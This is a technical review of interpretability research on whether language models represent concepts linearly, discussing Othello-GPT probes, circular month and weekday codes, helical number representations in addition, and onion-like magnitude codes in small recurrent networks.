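Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 512 dimensions, trained only to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that nonlinear probes could recover the board from the model's activations and that linear probes did poorly. Nanda and colleagues relabelled the stones from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours". The table gives the percentage of squares each probe classified correctly, with "empty" as a third option.

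| Probe | First layer | Fourth layer | Eighth layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 62.2 | 75.0 | 74.4 |
| Nonlinear, black or white | 63.4 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| Linear, mine or yours | 90.9 | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| Linear, untrained network | 37.0 | 35.5 | 34.5 |

The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" is most accurate in the seventh layer, at 99.6 per cent, and its accuracy barely falls by the end of the network. This is what we would expect if a concept fades only when the next token doesn't depend on it, but one concept in one small network is not much evidence.

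The 75 per cent accuracy for black and white is close to what guessing the colours would give. Averaged over a full game, about 47 per cent of the squares are empty, and empty squares get the same label under both schemes. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each stone at random would score about 73 per cent.

Researchers who can relabel a concept until a linear probe works might always find something linear, so Nanda and colleagues tested their probe directions with interventions. They added the directions to the activations to turn one of the opponent's stones into the player's own, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 2.72 errors per position without the intervention and 0.10 with it. An earlier, more complicated method that used nonlinear probes left 0.12. The model's moves therefore depend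 on the direction, and "mine" and "yours" are more than convenient labels. However, the researchers found these labels by looking at the model. The explanation from the rules of the game would be stronger if someone had used it to predict the result.

The model doesn't depend entirely on the board either. From about the middle of the game, it increasingly computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes recover the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may suffice when few squares are empty.

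A small network can represent the board linearly without using that representation, which the linear-reader argument doesn't predict. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a transformer with one layer and one attention head makes legal moves about 95 per cent of the time, and that linear probes read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of larger models. But interventions showed that it doesn't use this information to choose its moves, whereas a network with four layers does. Attention may produce the linear representation with little computation. Nanda and colleagues found heads in a larger model that attend only to a player's own moves or only to the opponent's, and adding up each player's moves already gives a fair guess about who owns each square.

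*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the experiment to seven kinds of model, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, because earlier work had mostly used small ones. Such replications can show whether the board representation depends on the architecture, but not how these models represent concepts in ordinary language, where we can't use the rules of a game to work out which concepts a layer needs.

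The untrained network in the table is a control for what a probe can extract without any learning. Its accuracy is suspiciously low. Always choosing the most likely state of each square at that point in the game gives 61.8 per cent, and a well-fitted probe should match that on almost any network that encodes the move number. The control therefore probably understates what a probe can extract from an untrained network. This matters because the probe for "mine" and "yours" already reaches 90.9 per cent in the first layer, and the control is needed to judge how much of that comes from training.

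The same control would be useful for language. An untrained transformer still carries information about which words it received, so probes for sentiment could partly succeed by recognising words such as "awful". The earliest OLMo checkpoint that Merullo and colleagues measured had already been trained on 41 billion tokens. Researchers could separate what training adds from what the words and the architecture already provide by measuring parallelism in each layer before training and at later checkpoints.

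## Circles, spirals and magnitude codes as tests of the explanations

Exceptions to linearity are useful tests of these explanations, because a good explanation should also predict which concepts won't have a direction. Researchers have found circular representations of days and months, spiral representations of numbers, and a code in small recurrent networks that stores information in the lengths of vectors.

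### Days and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for concepts that need more than one dimension. They excluded two-dimensional representations that some rotation of the axes splits into independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as breeds of dog.

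Engels and colleagues started from the directions that sparse autoencoders use to rebuild activations. Two perpendicular directions are enough to rebuild a circle, but most points on it need both at once. Training penalises every active direction, so an autoencoder tends to learn many directions spaced around the circle, with neighbouring ones similar. They therefore grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked for shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century each lay on a circle in calendar order. An automatic score for irreducibility ranked these three groups 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral.

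The researchers then asked questions such as "Two days from Monday is".

| Model | Weekday questions right, of 49 | Month questions right, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

To test whether the two larger models use the circle, the researchers fitted a map from the first five principal components to a circle. They then moved the activation for, say, "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral, they also tried points off the circle and found that the answer depended on the angle. The plane the autoencoder had found without day labels worked nearly as well as the fitted one.

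GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing at calendar arithmetic, so that task can't be the reason it learned them. The text it was trained on is a better candidate.

### How twelve months give sines and cosines

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the circle from the same kind of co-occurrence table that produced parallel differences for yes-or-no attributes. They assume translation symmetry, which means that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar.

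Suppose a month's entry with itself is 1, and the entry halves with each month of distance, down to 1/64 for months half a year apart. Each row of the table is then the row above shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a table circulant. Number the months j = 0 to 11, write c(m) for the entry at distance m, and multiply the table by the list cos(30°·j). The result for month j is

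Σ c(m)·cos(30°(j + m)) = cos(30°j)·Σ c(m)·cos(30°m) − sin(30°j)·Σ c(m)·sin(30°m),

where m runs from −5 to 6. The last sum is zero, because m and −m have the same entry and opposite sines. The table has therefore only rescaled the list, which makes the list an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is Σ c(m)·cos(30°m), or 1.98. The same steps work for sin(30°·j), with the same eigenvalue, and for waves that complete several cycles a year.

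| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95 |
| 1 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.33 |

Apart from the coordinate that is the same for every month, the two strongest coordinates of month j are 0.58·cos(30°j) and 0.58·sin(30°j), where j = 0 for January. January is at (0.58, 0), February at (0.50, 0.29), April at (0, 0.58) and July at (−0.58, 0). The months lie on a circle rather than an ellipse because the sine and cosine have the same eigenvalue.

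In this plane, the step from January to February is (−0.08, 0.29) and the step from July to August is (0.08, −0.29), so "one month later" has a parallelism of −1 between winter and summer. With all the waves included, no two of the twelve steps have a positive cosine. Their average cosine is −1/11, because the steps lead back to January and so add up to zero. But every month can be mapped to the next by the same matrix, which rotates each pair of coordinates by a fixed angle. The relation is therefore linear in the sense that Marconato and colleagues use for "is the capital of", even though it has no single direction.

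"Summer" against "winter", however, does have a direction in the same plane. The theory therefore predicts which concepts get a direction. It makes a different prediction for sequences with two ends, such as historical years. For these sequences, the strongest wave completes between half a cycle and one cycle over the whole timeline. If the entries fall by a factor of e (about 2.7) over half the timeline, this wave rises steadily through the middle 77 per cent, so one direction alone gives a rough date. Adding faster waves lets a linear probe recover the year more exactly.

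### Testing the symmetry

Karkada and colleagues computed vectors for 25,000 words from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. Months lay on a loop and years on an open curve, much as predicted, and activations in the language model Gemma 2 2B had similar shapes. Some deviations have plausible causes. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers unusually heavily. The researchers left "May" out when computing the axes for the Wikipedia vectors because it is also a verb. Gemma can use the rest of the sentence to tell the two meanings apart, and its circle of months becomes more regular from layer to layer. The theory doesn't explain that improvement because its proofs concern only word vectors.

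The circle of months doesn't depend on the symmetry among the months' own entries. When Karkada and colleagues set all of these entries to zero, the months still formed a circle in vectors with 1,000 dimensions. They attribute this to the many other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach". Each additional seasonal word strengthens the yearly wave, while the number of entries among the months stays at 144. In a small table with only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, the circle again remained after the deletion, but it disappeared when number words replaced the seasonal ones. Word analogies also still work after a similar deletion.

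*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including the one that relates major and minor chords, and recovers the circle of fifths from music theory.

These results favour the explanations that start from regularities in text. Lemma 8 allows parallel differences only where log-odds are proportional, and it gives no reason to expect proportional log-odds for "February" over "January" and "August" over "July". Jiang and colleagues' proof about gradient descent covers only yes-or-no concepts, so it makes no prediction for a cycle. Complete neural collapse would put all twelve months equally far apart, so the circle suggests that these models stopped well short of it. Superposition needs only a small change to fit the circle, which Engels and colleagues make by replacing nearly perpendicular directions with nearly perpendicular subspaces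 of a few dimensions.

### What a linear reader gains from a bent circle

A linear reader can use a circle, but neighbouring months overlap on a flat circle even more than weekdays do. A neuron that reads along January's position receives 87 per cent of its full signal on February. With all the waves included, the inner product of two months equals their entry in the table, so the signal on February falls to 50 per cent.

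Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, make this argument in general terms. A simple arc is enough if the network needs only the number z, but the curve has to bend through more dimensions if later layers also need to compute z² and z³ as weighted sums of the activations. They replotted Mistral's representations of days and months with a third principal component and found that the circles also rise and fall along it, which the usual two-dimensional plots don't show.

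Their main theorem relates distances along such a curve to distances between the concept's values. Suppose that the vectors for two nearby values at distance d have cosine similarity g(d²), for some smooth, decreasing function g. If the vectors have length 1, the squared gap between them is 2 − 2g(d²), or about −2g′(0)·d² when d is small, so each short step along the curve is √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the step between the values. Adding up the steps shows that the same factor applies to whole paths. In GPT-2, the order of the twentieth-century years along the curve matched the calendar almost perfectly (a rank correlation above 0.99).

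The two theories disagree about very short distances, and the twelve months are spaced too far apart to show which is right. Karkada and colleagues find that co-occurrence falls off roughly as exp(−d/σ), where σ sets how fast. This function has a sharp peak at d = 0, so it isn't a smooth function of d², and Modell and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it. If the exponential held at arbitrarily small distances, the curve formed by the representations would be infinitely long.

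### Seven spokes

Modell and colleagues treat many such features as continuous, and Engels and colleagues found some support for this with weekdays. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but concluded that the space between the days is empty.

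Naming an hour moved a weekday's position on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Gupta and colleagues then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the weekday's activation halfway to the next day. This changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. An equally large push outside the circle's plane, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. Time of day therefore seems to have its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the circle.

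Uncertainty about the day didn't produce activations at angles between the days either. As sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" became more evenly balanced, the activations stayed near one day's angle and moved towards the centre of the circle. In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, the weekdays formed seven clusters after the researchers subtracted the shift that each context gives to all seven days. Steering around the circle in layer 2 also changed the model's later activations in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. This last result is weaker evidence, because it is partly due to the weekdays being discrete tokens in the output.

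On this evidence, weekdays are closer to ordinary linear features than the circle suggests. Each day has its own direction, distance from the centre reflects confidence, and the seven directions lie in the same plane. The symmetry theory is compatible with this, since it predicts only where the seven points lie, not what is between them. Modell and colleagues' theorem implies nothing about this case, because seven separate values contain no continuous path.

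It is also less certain that models always compute with the circle. In 2026 work cited by Gupta and colleagues, Sheridan Feucht and colleagues argue that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts using ordinary base-10 addition.

### Numbers on a helix

Numbers combine a line with circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of them right. They modelled the activation for a number a as a matrix times the list

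a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

With a single period, this is a helix, which rises steadily as it turns. Different concepts take different shapes within it. A single direction represents whether a number a is even, because cos(πa) is 1 when a is even and −1 when a is odd. The last digit lies on a circle, and size along a line.

To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the one the helix gives for the correct number, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. They compared this with inserting the whole activation, its first nine principal components, or a nine-term polynomial in the first number.

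| Task | Whole activation | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix does best on addition and subtraction. The principal components do better on three other tasks, so numbers probably have further structure. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the helix probably doesn't work just because its formula can fit anything.

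In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn that into scores for the answer. Combining the helices means adding angles, like turning the hand of a clock. This requires products, since cos(θ + φ) = cos θ·cos φ − sin θ·sin φ, and a matrix alone can't multiply two of its inputs together. Adding two positions on a plain line would be easier because it takes no nonlinear step.

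The circles may help by making the answer easier to read. Suppose all four circles have the same size, and a linear reader scores each candidate answer by projecting onto that candidate's position on the circles. The right answer scores 4, one that is off by one scores 1.12, and one that is off by ten scores 3.81. On the circle with period 100 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour 0.998. The circles with shorter periods therefore separate neighbouring numbers that the period-100 circle barely distinguishes. A strict claim of one direction per concept fails here, but the code still suits readers whose first step is to multiply by a matrix.

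Translation symmetry could also produce the helix. If two numbers occur together more often when their difference is a multiple of ten, the eigenvectors include waves with periods of 10, 5 and 2. They could equally include periods of 3.33 and 2.5, which don't stand out in GPT-J. Karkada and colleagues tested their theory on months, years and places, so extending it to the helix is conjecture.

### A code like an onion

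The strongest exception is in gated recurrent unit networks (GRUs), which read one token at a time and store all their memory in a single vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. Small networks represented each symbol with the same direction at every position in the sequence and encoded the position in the vector's length.

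The code can work even with a single number. If symbol A is 1 and B is −1, and successive tokens are multiplied by 1, 0.4 and 0.16, the sequence A, B, A becomes 1 − 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76. The later terms are too small to change the sign of the sum, so a positive sum means the first token is A. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, so the second token is B. Adding 0.4 leaves 0.16, so the third is A. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network decodes it by removing one token at a time, like layers of an onion.

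A linear probe for the second token fails in this example. The second token is A when the sum is near 1.4 or −0.6, and B when it is near 0.6 or −1.4, so no threshold separates the two. However, changing the second token from A to B always lowers the sum by 0.8, whatever the other tokens are. The concept differences are therefore parallel, with a parallelism of 1, and steering with a fixed vector works. This is the reverse of the earlier example, where a probe succeeded although the parallelism was zero.

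The trained networks behaved the same way. In the table, the probes had to predict the whole sequence at once. The subspace edit is meant to change a token by replacing the values in a set of dimensions reserved for its position. The onion edit adds a vector that depends only on the position and the two symbols. All figures are percentages.

| Units | Sequences repeated correctly | Linear probe | Subspace edit | Onion edit | Linear probe, no feedback |
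|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95 | 1 | 0 | 83 | 31 |
| 64 | 97 | 1 | 0 | 87 | 89 |
| 128 | 100 | 31 | 1 | 89 | 98 |
| 256 | 100 | 89 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| 512 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 95 | 100 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 94 | 100 |

A nonlinear probe did little better on the smallest networks, with 2 and 4 per cent. The onion edit also works on the largest networks, which store each position in its own dimensions, so the edit's success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion code. The probes' failure is better evidence for distinguishing the two codes.

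Network size only partly explains which code a network learns. The last column shows results for networks that didn't receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence. With 64 units, such a network solved the task perfectly, and a linear probe read 89 per cent of its sequences. Its 64 dimensions were therefore enough to store the 270 combinations of nine positions and 30 symbols in a mostly linear code. A network that does receive each token it has just produced can subtract it to expose the next, so it needs only 30 distinguishable directions. Superposition is thus one of several ways to store more features than dimensions, and the feedback in the task influences which one a small network learns.

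A GRU can store tokens in a magnitude code even though it begins each update by multiplying the stored vector by matrices and chooses each output with another matrix. Linear readers alone therefore don't force a network to store everything linearly. The argument still holds in a narrower form, in which a concept needs a direction only by the time the network uses it. At every step, the next token to repeat dominates the sum, so the output matrix can read it, and the tokens after it don't need to be readable yet. Similarly, the log-odds theorems still hold because they cover only what affects the next token.

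Transformers have less use for onion codes. Attention can look up an earlier token at its own position, so the model doesn't have to squeeze a sequence into one vector, and an onion code gives access only in a fixed order. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists an onion code only for the GRU. Its nonlinear examples from transformers are circles, spirals and features defined by closeness to a central point. Csordás and colleagues suspect that onion codes can also arise in transformers, but they didn't test this. Large language models store far more features than they have dimensions, and when they generate text they receive each token they have just produced, the same feedback that the small GRUs relied on.
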